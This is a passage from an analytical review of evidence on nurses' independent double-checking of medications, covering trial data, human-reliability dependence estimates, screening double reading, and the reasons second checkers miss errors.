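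It does not show that single-checking is equally safe either, because it counted only the errors that staff reported. The published confidence interval, 0.02% to 0.08%, appears to be for the rate of reported events, which the team must have calculated differently from the figures in 2021. If so, there were between 8 and 30 reports in nearly 38,000 doses. With so few reports, even a doubling of the true error rate could be mistaken for chance variation.

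Staff report very few of the errors they make. Macquarie University's *Study medication error reporting not indicative of patient safety* summarises research that compared audits and direct observation with incident reports at two Australian hospitals. Observers found clinical errors, such as a wrong dose, in 27.4% of the doses they watched, and errors that could have harmed the patient in 10.2%. None of these errors appeared in the hospitals' reporting systems.

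Error reports may be especially misleading when a hospital removes the second nurse. A nurse who misreads an order does not know there is an error to report, and the colleague who might have noticed is no longer there. Reported errors could then stay level while actual errors rise. Deaths and length of stay do not depend on reporting, but they are imprecise measures of medication errors in intensive care, where children may die or stay longer for many other reasons.

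An outpatient cancer centre in Singapore also ended mandatory double-checks, after trying and failing to make them independent. Staff reported six to eight errors a year before the change and four a year afterwards. Again, these figures are reassuring only if staff reported a similar share of errors in both periods.

Surveys have the same weakness. The Italian survey *Medical error in neonatal units* covered procedures and errors in 89 units. Units that double-checked the preparation of only high-alert drugs had six times the odds of reporting frequent errors, compared with units that checked every drug (interval 2.11 to 18.6). Units with no double-checks had only 1.65 times the odds of units that checked every drug (0.52 to 5.36), though they should have had the highest odds if checking fewer drugs led to more errors. Units that had reported many errors may have introduced selective checks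 in response, or units with selective checks may have been more willing to report errors.

The result from Grand Rapids may also depend on the hospital's technology. Patient Safety Solutions suspects that computers were already calculating the doses and barcode scanners were doing much of the second nurse's work. Dropping the rule could do more harm on a ward without those tools. The site gives the example of a death at Vanderbilt, where a nurse mistakenly gave a patient a paralysing drug in an area with no barcode scanner.

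### Why the error rates are so far apart

When double-checks were required in Sydney, the error rate was about 240 times the single-nurse rate in the 1992 trial. Most of that gap seems to come from differences in how the researchers looked for errors.

| Study | Medicines | How researchers found errors | Errors per 1,000 doses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geriatric wards, 1992 | Tablets, inhaled drugs, creams | Charts and incident reports | 2 to 3 |
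| Sydney, optional checks | Creams, vitamins, oral antibiotics, inhaled drugs | Observers, then comparison with charts | 347 |
| Sydney, required checks | Most other children's medicines | Observers, then comparison with charts | 716 |
| Grand Rapids | High-risk drugs in intensive care | Staff reports | Under 1 |

The medicines in the first two rows are broadly similar, yet the rates differ more than a hundredfold. Intensive care, where very sick children receive high-risk drugs, has the lowest rate of all. The rates are therefore not a reliable measure of real danger.

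A chart shows only what the doctor ordered and what the nurse recorded. If a nurse draws up the wrong amount without noticing, the chart will still show the right dose, but an observer can see what is in the syringe. The review *Drug Administration Errors in Hospital Inpatients* concludes that observation is more reliable than staff reports or chart reviews. It also finds that the two usual ways of counting opportunities for error give identical results, so the denominator is unlikely to explain the gap.

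The error rate also depends on what counts as an error. The Sydney team used the broad definition of an administration error introduced earlier, which has 15 categories, so its total includes many small lapses in preparing or giving a drug. The team excluded doses given at the wrong time, which would have raised the rate further.

The type of medicine makes some difference to error rates. Halligan and colleagues cite estimates that 5.6% of oral doses and 35% of intravenous doses contain an error. This sixfold difference is far too small to account for the range in the table.

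Studies can miss a benefit whether they rely on staff reports or on observers. A study may have too few errors to detect a change if staff report almost none. When observers count every error, serious ones may be a small share of the total, so a second nurse could prevent some of them without noticeably changing the overall rate. The Sydney study partly addresses this second problem by rating severity. Its odds ratio for more severe errors was 0.86, with an interval of 0.65 to 1.15, so a moderate benefit again can't be ruled out.

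### What would settle the question

A convincing trial would assign wards at random to double-check or not, use trained observers to count errors, and have someone who does not know the ward's policy judge the errors. The observers would also have to record whether the nurses really checked separately. No ward study has yet done all of this.

Detecting a reduction in harm would take a much larger study. Koyama and colleagues cite estimates that 20% to 25% of doses contain an administration error. If the rate is 20%, and 2% of those errors cause harm, then about 4 doses in 1,000 are harmful. A trial would need roughly 55,000 doses in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a reduction to 3 in 1,000 at the usual threshold for statistical significance, and more to allow for differences between wards. By comparison, the Sydney team's seven observers recorded 5,140 doses in 22 weeks.

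An English programme called SaSI-MEDs is working towards a randomised trial. Halligan, Baxter and colleagues say the programme aims to find out whether hospitals can do less double-checking and save money without increasing harm to patients. It began in January 2025 with a five-year grant of about £2.3 million from the National Institute for Health and Care Research (NIHR), a public research funder.

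The programme first set out to observe current practice. The Health Research Authority's *SaSI-MEDs* summary describes a study, given ethical approval in July 2025, of at least two services in each of three hospital trusts. Observers were to record how nurses double-check, which errors they catch and which they miss. This would fill an important gap, because the Sydney study measured the errors that remained, not how many the second nurse had stopped. The team has used the observations to plan its next stage but has not yet published the results.

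The next stage is a feasibility study on six wards or services in three trusts. Under the *SAM-I Work Package 3 Research Protocol* (Fylan, Lawton and colleagues, 2026), these sites will make single-checking the default. The electronic record will no longer require a second signature, nurses will receive training in safe single-checking, and managers will commit to a no-blame response if something goes wrong. Newly qualified and temporary nurses can use a "supported single check", in which they prepare the dose themselves and ask a colleague about one specific point, such as a difficult calculation. This is closer to the voluntary checks in Sydney than to working entirely alone.

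The study was not yet recruiting when ISRCTN (2026), a registry of clinical studies, listed it on 7 August. NIHR ARC Yorkshire and Humber's *SAM-I Feasibility Study* page now lists it as under way, running from September 2026 to September 2027, although the registry lists completion by April 2028.

The feasibility study is meant to test whether wards can change to single-checking and whether researchers can measure the results reliably. It will not show whether single-checking is safe, because observers expect to watch between 180 and 540 doses before the change and the same number after it, and the team plans no statistical test of the difference.

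If it goes well, a larger trial will randomise groups of staff and patients together, probably by ward or service, with some switching to single-checking earlier than others. The team must first choose a non-inferiority margin, which is the largest increase in errors it would still accept as "no worse". If a ward makes 20 errors per 100 doses, the trial might have to rule out an increase to more than 22. With a wide margin, single-checking could pass even if it causes some additional errors, but a narrow margin might require more observations than the team can collect.

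The trial should show whether hospitals can safely drop double-checks as nurses actually perform them. It is unlikely to settle whether dropping them is safe for cancer drugs, because the feasibility study excludes cancer and blood-disease wards. It also won't show whether a few strictly separate checks would protect patients better than one nurse alone, unless the researchers add a group of wards that perform them.

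## What separate checking adds when it is really done

ISMP estimates that independent double-checks can detect up to 95% of errors. Researchers cannot test this on wards because nurses there almost never check separately. In Sydney, they did so for 1% of the required checks. The evidence comes instead from pharmacies and from simulations in which researchers plant errors and count how many the nurses find.

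### The pharmacy studies

Two pharmacy studies produced the 95% figure. Campbell and Facchinetti (1998) tracked dispensing errors on control charts, which show whether a rate has changed by more than its usual random variation. An independent check caught 95% of the errors, cutting the error rate from 5% to 0.25%. ISMP's arithmetic applies the same proportion to a higher starting rate. Grasha and colleagues (2001) planted errors in medication carts and sample orders, and checkers again found 95%. According to ISMP, the checkers' workload and time on shift did not affect the result.

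The planted errors give the firmer figure, because in a working pharmacy nobody knows how many errors everyone missed.

A pharmacy check is easier to keep separate than a bedside check, and probably easier to do well. The pharmacy checker compares the finished product with the order before the product leaves the pharmacy. A second nurse at the bedside may also have to verify the patient's identity, the pump settings and the line, often after interrupting other work and with the first nurse present.

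Swain and Guttmann drew on studies of factory inspectors, who found between 30% and 90% of defects. Inspectors did best when they took an active part in the work and looked for only a few well-defined defects, and worst when they watched passively, when defects were rare, or when they had to look for several kinds at once. Comparing a label with an order is closer to the conditions in which inspectors did best than a bedside check is.

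Grasha and colleagues also had a less encouraging result, which ISMP lists in the same table. They checked about 5,700 finished prescriptions awaiting collection and found an error rate of 4.2%. If these prescriptions had already been through a check that catches 95% of errors, 84% of them must have been wrong to begin with. That isn't credible, so either many had never had a second check or routine checks caught far fewer than 95% of errors.

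ISMP says "up to" 95%, but it calculates as though an ordinary hospital could expect one of the highest detection rates in the table.

### An easy error and a hard one

Douglass and colleagues (2018) planted two errors in a simulated case of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They randomly assigned 22 pairs of emergency and critical-care nurses to single-checking and 21 pairs to double-checking.

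| Planted error | Caught by single-check group | Caught by double-check group |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong dose for the patient's weight | 9% | 33% |
| Wrong vial | 54% | 100% |

A nurse can spot a wrong vial by reading its label, but spotting a wrong weight-based dose requires finding the patient's weight and doing the calculation. Calculations may be easier than comparisons to check independently, as Pfeiffer and colleagues argue, but a second nurse who skips the calculation can't detect a wrong dose, even when working separately from the first.

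The dose-error percentages represent 2 of 22 pairs and 7 of 21, a difference that could be due to chance. Chance is a poor explanation for the vial result, because a split as uneven as roughly 12 of 22 against 21 of 21 would occur less than once in 1,000 trials if the two methods were equally good. The true difference may be larger, because four of the pairs assigned to single-checking chose to double-check.

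Still, two-thirds of the double-checking pairs missed the wrong dose. AHRQ PSNet's *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check* (2018), a summary on a US government patient-safety site, also reports that double-checking found more errors but missed many.

ISMP reports that some errors also went uncorrected because an inexperienced first nurse suspected a mistake and a more experienced second nurse talked them out of acting on it. In those cases, the second person made the check worse. A pair's detection rate therefore depends on how the two settle disagreements as well as on what each of them sees.

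### The 2026 simulation trial

Westbrook's team designed its 2026 trial to test independent checks directly and gave nurses many more errors to find. The team recruited 82 nurses from two children's hospitals and ran 41 two-hour simulations, each with two nurses. In the double-checking condition, each nurse separately verified the "five rights", a standard nursing list that includes the right drug and the right dose.

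Both nurses worked under both systems, and the researchers randomised the order of the systems and the sets of medicines. This guards against better nurses ending up in one group by chance. The nurses gave 1,160 doses and had 640 opportunities to detect an error. The table shows the share of errors they detected, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Nurses | Single check | Independent double-check | Adjusted ratio |
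|---|---|---|---|
| All | 66.3% (60.9 to 71.4) | 77.7% (72.9 to 81.9) | 1.11 (1.01 to 1.21) |
| Five or more years' experience | 63.2% (56.5 to 69.4) | 82.5% (77.0 to 86.8) | 1.26 (1.11 to 1.44) |
| Less than five years' experience | 73.0% (63.6 to 80.7) | 67.0% (57.3 to 75.4) | 0.98 (0.86 to 1.11) |

For all nurses, the raw detection rate rose from 66.3% with single-checking to 77.7% with double-checking, a gain of 11.4 percentage points, or 17% in relative terms. After adjustment for other factors, the ratio was 1.11, meaning that double-checking found 11% more errors than single-checking. The two figures of about 11 are easy to confuse, but the adjusted one is relative. Applied to a starting rate of 66.3%, it gives 73.6%, a gain of only about 7 points. The interval for the adjusted ratio runs from almost no benefit to a relative gain of 21%.

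Experienced nurses gained much more than the average, while early-career nurses showed no measurable gain. The confidence intervals for the two ratios barely touch, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole difference. Experienced nurses may have gained more partly because they caught fewer errors alone than early-career nurses did, which left them more room to improve. But the difference in how many errors the two groups caught alone is small enough that it could be due to chance.

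The researchers also looked for social loafing by comparing nurses working alone with nurses working as the first checker in a pair. Early-career nurses detected 26% more errors alone than as first checkers. At that ratio, a nurse who caught 73 of 100 errors alone would catch about 58 when a colleague was going to check afterwards.

The same nurses found fewer errors when they checked first in a pair than when they checked alone. Westbrook attributes this to weaker individual accountability when people share a task, but the comparison measures how many errors nurses found, not how hard they tried. A junior nurse might also do worse because a colleague's presence is distracting or makes them nervous.

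In the same article, Westbrook says that social loafing keeps double-checking from improving error detection. The trial doesn't support a claim that broad, because independent double-checking did improve detection overall. The results better fit her narrower argument that the benefit is too inconsistent to justify requiring these checks everywhere.

The independent checks also took 4.96 minutes longer for each set of medicines (interval 2.10 to 7.83). Whether the extra time is worthwhile depends on how many errors there are to find. The simulation gave nurses more than one chance to detect an error for every two doses, and a ward where serious errors are rare would benefit much less from the same five minutes. Nurses may also catch a smaller share of errors on such a ward, if they resemble the factory inspectors who did worst when defects were rare.

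### How often the second nurse missed the same error

The trial's detection rates let us estimate how much the two nurses' misses overlapped. Of 1,000 errors, a nurse working alone would miss 337. If a second nurse had the same miss rate and found those 337 no harder to catch than the rest, that nurse would miss about 114 of them (33.7%). The pair would then catch 88.6% of the 1,000 errors.

In the trial, pairs caught 77.7% of errors, so they missed 223 in 1,000. On these figures, the second nurse missed 223 of the 337 errors that the first had missed, or 66%, which is about twice the rate at which a single nurse missed errors in general.

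This changes ISMP's result considerably. If errors get past the first nurse on 10% of tasks and the second nurse misses 66% of those errors, 6.6% of tasks end in an uncaught error instead of 0.5%. The comparison isn't exact, because ISMP's example involves the first nurse's own mistakes, whereas researchers planted the errors in the trial. A colleague may well be better at catching another nurse's slip than at catching a flaw in material that misleads them both.

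The 66% estimate is also uncertain. Using the adjusted ratio instead of the raw rates gives 78%, and that ratio's interval corresponds to a range of 59% to 98%. Even 59% is well above the 33.7% expected under full independence.

A small simulation at a British children's hospital gave a more favourable result. The 21 nurses detected 49 of 76 planted problems when working alone (64%) and 37 of 42 when working in pairs (88%). The pairs did about as well as two fully independent checkers, who would be expected to detect 87%. But the pairs missed only five problems, so a few more misses would have changed the result noticeably.

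### The handbook's formula

For pairs of nuclear-plant workers that nobody has measured, Swain and Guttmann use a formula to estimate how often the second misses what the first has missed. It starts with the checker's ordinary miss rate, *p*, and moves it part of the way towards 100%:

P(B misses | A has missed) = *p* + *d* × (1 − *p*)

Here *d* is the degree of dependence. It is 0 for full independence and 1 for complete dependence, with three levels in between at 0.05, 0.15 and 0.5. For the trial's single-check miss rate of 33.7%, the formula gives:

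| Level of dependence | *d* | Share of A's misses that B also misses | Errors the pair catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 33.7% | 88.6% |
| Low | 0.05 | 37.0% | 87.5% |
| Moderate | 0.15 | 43.6% | 85.3% |
| High | 0.5 | 66.9% | 77.5% |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 66.3% |

The observed 77.7% almost exactly matches the formula's result for high dependence. The match is partly luck, because Swain and Guttmann chose these levels by judgement. They considered spacing them evenly, at about 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, but rejected this because the results for low dependence were then too far from independence. They described the final values as interim and doubted that anyone would fully solve the problem.

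They did, however, recommend assuming high dependence in situations much like this one. When one person does a task while another reads out the procedure and checks, they advised assuming that the checker misses half of the errors. They advised the same assumption for a second inspector who follows a first. They gave no credit for a third inspector on a routine task, because they thought that by then people expect to find nothing wrong and may see the assignment as make-work.

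An electronics experiment that Swain and Guttmann cite gives this some support. Experienced inspectors found 45% of the defects on the first inspection and about another 15% on each of the next two. Of every 100 defects, the first inspection therefore missed 55, and the second caught about 15 of those and missed the other 40, or about 73%. That miss rate falls between the moderate and high levels. The inspectors knew they were in an experiment and treated it as a challenge, so Swain and Guttmann expected repeated checks to work less well in ordinary plant operations.

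Their guidelines for choosing a level also help explain why separate checks can remain dependent. They expected dependence to rise when two tasks are close together in time and place, and when the people involved have similar training and status. Two nurses who trained in the same way and check the same syringe minutes apart meet all these conditions, even if they don't speak to each other.

Swain and Guttmann give the example of someone checking their own tax return. A person who adds up a column of figures twice from top to bottom is likely to repeat a mistake. Adding from bottom to top the second time makes the second sum less dependent on the first, and waiting a day before redoing it nearly eliminates the dependence. Neither change helps with an ambiguous instruction on the form, which the person will probably read the same way the next day.

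Later methods rely less on what two tasks have in common, such as the same people or location. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has developed a model that analysts can use instead to examine how the failure of one action changes the circumstances of the next. At the bedside, an analyst using this approach might ask what the second nurse sees after the first has prepared the wrong dose. The second nurse may see a neatly labelled syringe that gives no reason for doubt.

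### Experience and loafing

The same calculation gives very different results for the two groups of nurses.

| Nurses | Missed alone | Missed by pairs | Expected from pairs under full independence | Implied share of first nurse's misses that the second also missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 36.8% | 17.5% | 13.5% | 48% |
| Early-career | 27.0% | 33.0% | 7.3% | 122% |

Experienced pairs show close to moderate dependence, for which the formula gives 46%. Separate checking raised their detection rate from 63.2% to 82.5%, most of the way to the theoretical 86.5% for two fully independent checkers.

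The figure for early-career nurses is above 100%, which is impossible because a second nurse cannot miss more errors than the first lets through. It is that high because the calculation assumes that the first checker in a pair does as well as a nurse working alone, and the loafing result shows that early-career nurses did not. If they caught about 58 of every 100 errors as first checkers, they missed 42. The second nurse then missed 33 of those 42, or about 78%. This estimate is rough because it combines rates from different parts of the trial and treats both nurses in a pair as equally experienced.

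Loafing also complicates the estimate for all nurses. If both members of every pair lost as much performance as the early-career first checkers did, each would catch about 52.6% of errors instead of 66.3%. If their misses were otherwise unrelated, together they would catch about 77.5%, again almost exactly what the trial observed.

The overall result has at least two possible explanations. The nurses may have been as careful as ever but missed the same hard-to-spot errors, or they may have been less careful and missed different ones. Both probably contributed, since the loafing was most marked among early-career nurses. The remedy depends on which contributed more, because clearer labels and orders would help with shared difficulties, while loafing calls for some way to make each nurse feel responsible for the result.

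Swain and Guttmann thought it was a misconception that workers might be more reliable without a checker. Having a checker would have to cause more errors by the worker than the checker removes, and they knew of no such case in the work they studied. The early-career nurses come close to such a case, since pairs caught 67.0% of errors and single nurses 73.0%. But the adjusted ratio of 0.98 is compatible with anything from a 14% loss to an 11% gain, so the trial does not show that the second nurse made error detection worse.

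### Checks that are separate only on paper

The nurses in the trial checked separately because researchers set up the simulation that way. In ordinary work, people can undo the separation without meaning to.

Swain and Guttmann describe an assembly plant that put great emphasis on quality. At certain stages, an inspector had to watch a worker tighten a part with a torque wrench, which has a meter showing the force applied. The inspector was supposed to look up the correct value in separate procedures and read the meter over the worker's shoulder. In practice, the inspector got the value by asking the worker. The worker then turned the wrench while looking back at the inspector instead of at the meter, and stopped when the inspector said it was fine.

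The plant had two people, two sets of instructions and a record of an inspection, but only one source for the correct value. If done as designed, the check should have caught about 90% of wrong settings. Swain and Guttmann judged that in practice it amounted to no check, so an analyst who trusted the procedure would have underestimated the chance of failure by a factor of 10.

### Two readers for one mammogram

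Breast screening can build separate checking into the routine. In many European programmes, two radiologists or other trained readers examine each mammogram (breast X-ray) for signs of cancer. The second reader can open the original images without seeing what the first decided, whereas a second nurse often has to start with a syringe that the first has already filled. The two readers can also work at different times, so neither has to interrupt the other.

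In *Double Reading in Breast Cancer Screening* (2018), Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson, Stinton and colleagues analysed a year of records from 33 English screening centres, covering about 805,000 women. The second reader alone spotted 627 of the 7,055 cancers detected (8.9%), or about one for every 1,280 second readings. The invasive cancers among these tended to be smaller and less advanced, so finding them may matter less to survival than finding the others, although early detection is also the purpose of screening.

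These figures leave out cancers that both readers missed, so they don't give a detection rate for the second reader. For the same reason, they can't show how dependent the readers were on each other, whereas tests with planted errors can.

Adding a second reader also produces more false alarms. In the English data, the first reader wanted to recall 4.8% of women for further tests, and the two readers between them wanted to recall 6.2%. When the readers disagreed, the centres used arbitration, in which another reader or a group decides. This brought the final recall rate down to 4.1%, lower than the first reader's alone. The Douglass simulation had no such step, so a confident colleague could persuade a nurse to drop a correct suspicion.

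Klompenhouwer, Voogd, den Heeten and colleagues (2015) tested whether hiding the first reader's decision from the second reader helps. Their study, *Blinded double reading yields a higher programme sensitivity than non-blinded double reading at digital screening mammography*, covered about 87,000 screening examinations in the south of the Netherlands. The programme alternated between hiding the decision (blinded reading) and showing it (unblinded reading).

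The programme found 76% of cancers with unblinded reading and 83% with blinded reading, so the share missed fell by nearly a third, from 24% to 17%. The missed cancers included those that came to light between screening rounds. With blinded reading, the programme also referred more women for further tests (3.3% instead of 2.8%), and most of the additional referrals were false alarms. The number of cancers found at screening rose from 6.5 to 7.4 per 1,000 examinations, but this difference could be due to chance, so the evidence for a benefit rests mainly on the change in the share missed.

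This is among the most direct evidence that separation itself helps, since both arrangements used two readers and differed in what the second one knew. The size of the gain may not carry over to nursing. Reading a mammogram means judging a faint, ambiguous image, so a colleague's opinion can easily sway the reader, whereas a nurse can identify a wrong vial from its label.

Even a blinded reader knows that someone else is reading the same images, and so might try less hard. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* reports that very few experiments have tested whether people try less hard when they duplicate each other's checks. Most of these experiments compare people working alone with people who monitor something at the same time as a partner. Screening readers, however, usually work one after the other, as do two nurses when the second checks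 a dose the first prepared.

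## Why second checkers miss errors, and what makes them catch more

Keeping two checkers apart stops one from telling the other what to expect, but second checkers also miss errors for other reasons. In *Double checking medicines*, Armitage (2008) drew on interviews with frontline hospital staff and concluded that double-checking did not appear to prevent medication errors effectively. According to Patient Safety Solutions, Armitage's themes included deference to authority, reduced responsibility, interruptions, habit and lack of time. A bad label or layout can also mislead both checkers in the same way.

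### Expecting to see what a colleague saw

In the insulin example, the first nurse created the expectation by announcing the dose. One medication safety officer told Halligan and colleagues that many staff do not understand they have to check against the prescription, "not just against what nurse 1 tells you".

Checkers can also create the expectation themselves. Before running the Toronto simulation, the researchers watched nurses use a checklist in the hospital's chemotherapy unit. The second nurse was supposed to copy the settings from the infusion pump before looking at the order. But the information for the first items on the checklist was only on the order and the drug label, so nurses looked there first and knew what the pump should show before they read it.

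The researchers rewrote the list to begin with the pump settings, but in the simulation nurses caught 48 of 60 wrong settings with the new list, compared with 54 of 60 with the old one. The researchers realised that nurses who had just copied down the pump's settings then read the order expecting to find the same numbers. The new list had only moved the bias from one comparison to the next, which supports Pfeiffer and colleagues' argument that procedures can limit this bias but not remove it. Even so, the nurses caught 80% to 90% of these errors, so expectation alone is unlikely to explain the much lower detection rates in other studies.

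### Deferring to a colleague

A nurse who notices something odd has to decide whether to trust their own reading or their colleague's, which is harder when the colleague is senior. Zhao and colleagues describe interviews at a children's hospital in New Zealand, where junior nurses hesitated to ask senior ones for a check because they worried about annoying them or seeming to question their expertise. Deference can prevent a check from happening, and it can also undo one that has worked. In the Douglass simulation, some experienced nurses talked less experienced colleagues out of a correct suspicion.

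Trust can have a similar effect between equals. In focus groups at an Australian children's hospital, nurses said they were more likely to double-check when they had less confidence in the other nurses. This is a sensible way to use limited time, but it means the most trusted nurses' mistakes get the least scrutiny.

Interviews and focus groups show that deference happens, but not how many errors it lets through. Nurses may also underestimate how often it happens. Schwappach, Taxis and Pfeiffer (2018) surveyed 274 cancer nurses in three Swiss hospitals for *Oncology nurses’ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications*, and 90% said they could criticise a colleague who was inattentive during a double-check. Deference is also a problem for airlines when a junior pilot monitors a captain.

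### Leaving it to the other person

Psychologists have studied social loafing since the 1970s, and it is not limited to nurses. *Redundant systems influences on performance* (1997) describes an experiment with a routine error-checking task. Adding a second checker could increase or reduce people's accountability, depending on how the two jobs fitted together. Greater accountability led people to spend longer on the task and do it more accurately.

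More recent work suggests that loafing depends on whether anyone will know who missed what. *Redundant Automation Monitoring* found that people who shared the job of monitoring a machine caught 25% fewer failures than people working alone, but the difference disappeared when they expected individual feedback. Ward nurses rarely get such feedback, and two signatures beside a dose do not show who checked what.

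One English safety officer thought that each nurse "relies more on the other person's check than their own". Among the Swiss nurses, 30% said that some colleagues relied too much on the second person, but only 15% said they sometimes did so themselves. The 2026 simulation trial found that early-career nurses caught fewer errors when a colleague was due to check after them. This is better evidence because it did not depend on nurses judging their own effort.

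### Habit

Halligan and colleagues explain that a task people repeat often in the same setting takes less and less attention until it becomes automatic. ISMP describes a related shortcut called satisficing, in which a checker stops looking once the first details seem right. A nurse who rarely finds an error has little reason to keep looking.

In *Opioid Room of Horrors* (2025), Hannou, Nicorici and colleagues asked 86 pairs of staff in a Swiss geriatric department to prepare morphine and give it to a mannequin. Hospital policy required an independent double-check for opioids. The researchers divided this check into seven items, such as checking the patient's identity and looking at the original prescription, and the median pair completed one.

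During the double-check, the pairs were most likely to check the dose (48%), while 24% checked the patient's identity and 9% checked the route. But the dose least needed a second look, since 95% of pairs had drawn up the right volume, whereas 40% never noticed that the name and birth date on the wristband differed slightly from those in the record.

Habit may not be the only explanation. The pairs included doctors and healthcare assistants, and only 22% of participants rated their knowledge of the procedures as high before the session. But they knew two assessors were watching, so they may have been more careful than usual.

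### Interruptions

An interrupted checker can lose their place and skip an item, or skip the check altogether. Zhao and colleagues cite a survey at a British children's hospital in which 85% of 48 nurses called interruptions a barrier to double-checking, and 65% said that a second nurse was sometimes unavailable. Observers there saw more complete checks at weekends than on weekdays. Nurses in New Zealand described crowded, noisy medication rooms where colleagues could easily walk in and disturb them.

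Double-checks also cause interruptions. David Schwappach reported earlier results from the Swiss survey in *Medication double-checking procedures in clinical practice* (2016). Of the nurses who responded, 39% said that colleagues interrupted them one to five times a day to ask for a check, and another 20% said it happened more often. A nurse called away while preparing a drug may make a mistake when she or he returns to it. Studies of detection rates do not count such errors, so they may overstate how much double-checking benefits a ward.

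About 90% of the Swiss nurses agreed that conditions such as interruptions and poor lighting considerably increase the risk of error, yet 87% were sure they double-checked well despite pressure and interruptions.

### Labels and layouts that mislead both people

ISMP distinguishes endogenous errors, which arise in one person's head, from exogenous errors, which come from outside conditions such as a badly designed label or an unclear order. Even an independent check may miss an exogenous error, as the earlier example of a badly printed label showed.

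In Alberta, a 43-year-old woman with cancer received 5,250 mg of the chemotherapy drug fluorouracil over four hours instead of the intended four days, and died 22 days later. *Important Findings from an In-depth Analysis of a Medication Incident* (Dobish, Greenall and Hyland, 2007) explains why her pump ran at 28.8 mL an hour instead of 1.2.

To find the hourly rate, nurses had to divide the dose by the number of days, then by 24 hours, then by the drug's concentration. Leaving out the division by 24 gives 28.8, which is the correct number of millilitres per day. The pharmacy label showed both the daily and the hourly rate. A nurse who made this mistake and checked the label would therefore find 28.8 printed there, and the double-check also missed the error.

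When staff at another cancer centre later tested the same pump and label, someone programmed the same wrong rate. ISMP Canada also found seven earlier deaths in similar cases. Because the error recurred, it is hard to blame on one careless pair of nurses.

The cancer centre responded by adding a third independent check and removing the daily rate from the label, according to ISMP Canada's report on the case. The new label probably did more for safety, because a third nurse reading the old one could have made the same mistake. The province's cancer board also decided to use pumps that deliver fluorouracil at a preset rate, so no one has to enter a number.

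In the Swiss survey, 45% of nurses agreed that two people sometimes make the same mistake during a double-check, and 58% said that misleading information or the way staff fill in orders often complicates the check.

### How far practice is from independence

Most of the English policies that Halligan and colleagues examined do not tell nurses how to check separately. One policy that does tells the second person to do the calculation themselves before confirming the first person's answer. More often, policies require two practitioners to check details such as the patient, drug and dose, which they could do side by side while talking.

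Staff may not agree on what a second signature confirms. *Procedural and documentation variations in intravenous infusion administration* covers 16 English hospital trusts. At one of them, the people who wrote the policy intended the second signature to confirm the patient, the drug and the pump settings, but nurses in a focus group thought it confirmed only what was in the bag or syringe.

Even when nurses follow most of a checking procedure, they often skip the step that most needs independent thought. At the British children's hospital, they completed 11 of the 15 checking steps more than 90% of the time, but independently double-checked the dose calculation only 30% of the time.

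Many nurses also prefer to check together. When Schwappach asked the Swiss nurses for the essential feature of a good double-check, 54% chose two people checking together, 24% chose one person repeating the task without knowing the other's result, and 22% chose two people making the same checks one after the other. ISMP stated that three-quarters preferred to check together, but it seems to have added the 54% and the 22%, which overstates the preference.

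In the most common procedure, which 69% said their unit used routinely, two nurses read the order and the infusion label aloud to each other. Only 8% of the nurses who used this method said it found a discrepancy at least weekly. The figure was about 20% for two procedures in which staff repeated a check instead of reading aloud together. This does not prove that repeating the check works better, because nurses may have used those procedures at stages where there were more errors to find.

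*Double checking: a second look* (Hewitt, Chreim and Forster, 2015) drew on 85 interviews with healthcare staff in Canada. According to Schwappach's summary, staff gave "double-checking" various ambiguous meanings and assumed that others understood the term as they did.

### Reassurance or false security

Nearly all the Swiss nurses (95%) found it reassuring that a colleague would check the dangerous drugs they prepared. About half (49%) agreed that a double-check shares the responsibility, while only 18% agreed that it gives a false sense of safety.

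The reassurance is valuable to people who handle drugs that can kill a patient, but it becomes false security when they trust the check to catch more errors than it does. Many seem to, since 83% of the survey sample were confident that they detected every important inconsistency. In the 2026 simulation trial, even pairs checking independently missed more than a fifth of the planted errors. The two studies involved different nurses and tasks, but the gap between confidence and performance is large.

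It is harder to say whether this confidence makes nurses less careful. Two-thirds of the Swiss nurses said they were especially vigilant with a drug that required a double-check, reasoning that it must be dangerous. For them, the rule also served as a warning, which a hospital could provide with a label or an alert at much lower cost.

Some of the comfort probably comes from familiarity. Schwappach and colleagues cite a study of nurses who strongly opposed a switch to single-checking. Eighteen months after the switch, they welcomed it and said it made them feel more confident and more accountable. In the Swiss survey, 90% of nurses who routinely double-checked premedication (drugs given before chemotherapy to prevent side effects) wanted to double-check it, compared with 47% of nurses who did not routinely do so.

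The reassurance nurses get from a check is therefore weak evidence that it works. It may still be a reason to let them ask for help, as they will be able to do in the English feasibility study of single-checking.

### Naming the exact item

Checklists can counter habit by specifying exactly where the nurse should look. In the Toronto simulation, the old list had a general instruction at the top to check the label against the patient's armband, which nurses routinely ignored. The new list included a specific step for comparing the name and record number. The ten nurses caught 3 of 20 wrong-patient errors with the old list and 16 of 20 with the new one, the rise from 15% to 80% that ISMP cites. The new list did not take longer to complete.

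Vaguer instructions helped much less. Both lists told nurses to compare the label with the order without naming the details to compare, and nurses caught 9 of 20 mismatches with the old list and 12 of 20 with the new one. They caught none of the 30 inappropriate orders with either list, even though the new one prompted them to think critically. A checklist seems to help most with errors that its designers have foreseen. ISMP warns that too much detail in a checklist can discourage people from thinking about what it leaves out.

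### Making time for fewer checks

Zhao and colleagues found four studies of ways to get nurses to carry out required double-checks. Three of them measured compliance before and after the change:

| Setting | What the hospital did | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insulin on US rehabilitation units | Training, posters and stickers for the second nurse to sign | 35% | 72% |
| Infusion pumps in a US children's imaging service | Training, feedback and a check built into the pause before each procedure | 0% | 90% |
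| Dose calculations in Malaysian neonatal intensive care | Lectures, posters and a written procedure | 79% | 5% |

In the Malaysian study, nurses had trouble finding a second person and did not want to interrupt busy colleagues, and lectures could not change that. The imaging service instead scheduled the check for a time when staff had already stopped work. The check caught four pump errors before they reached a patient and caused no notable delays.

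These figures measure whether staff did or recorded a check, not what share of errors the checks caught. In the insulin study, a signed sticker counted as a check. The fourth study, at a hospital in China, reported 100% compliance with a rule requiring independent checks, based on inspections and nursing records. The records are poor evidence of independence, since an audit of signatures in Sydney would have shown almost as high a compliance rate.

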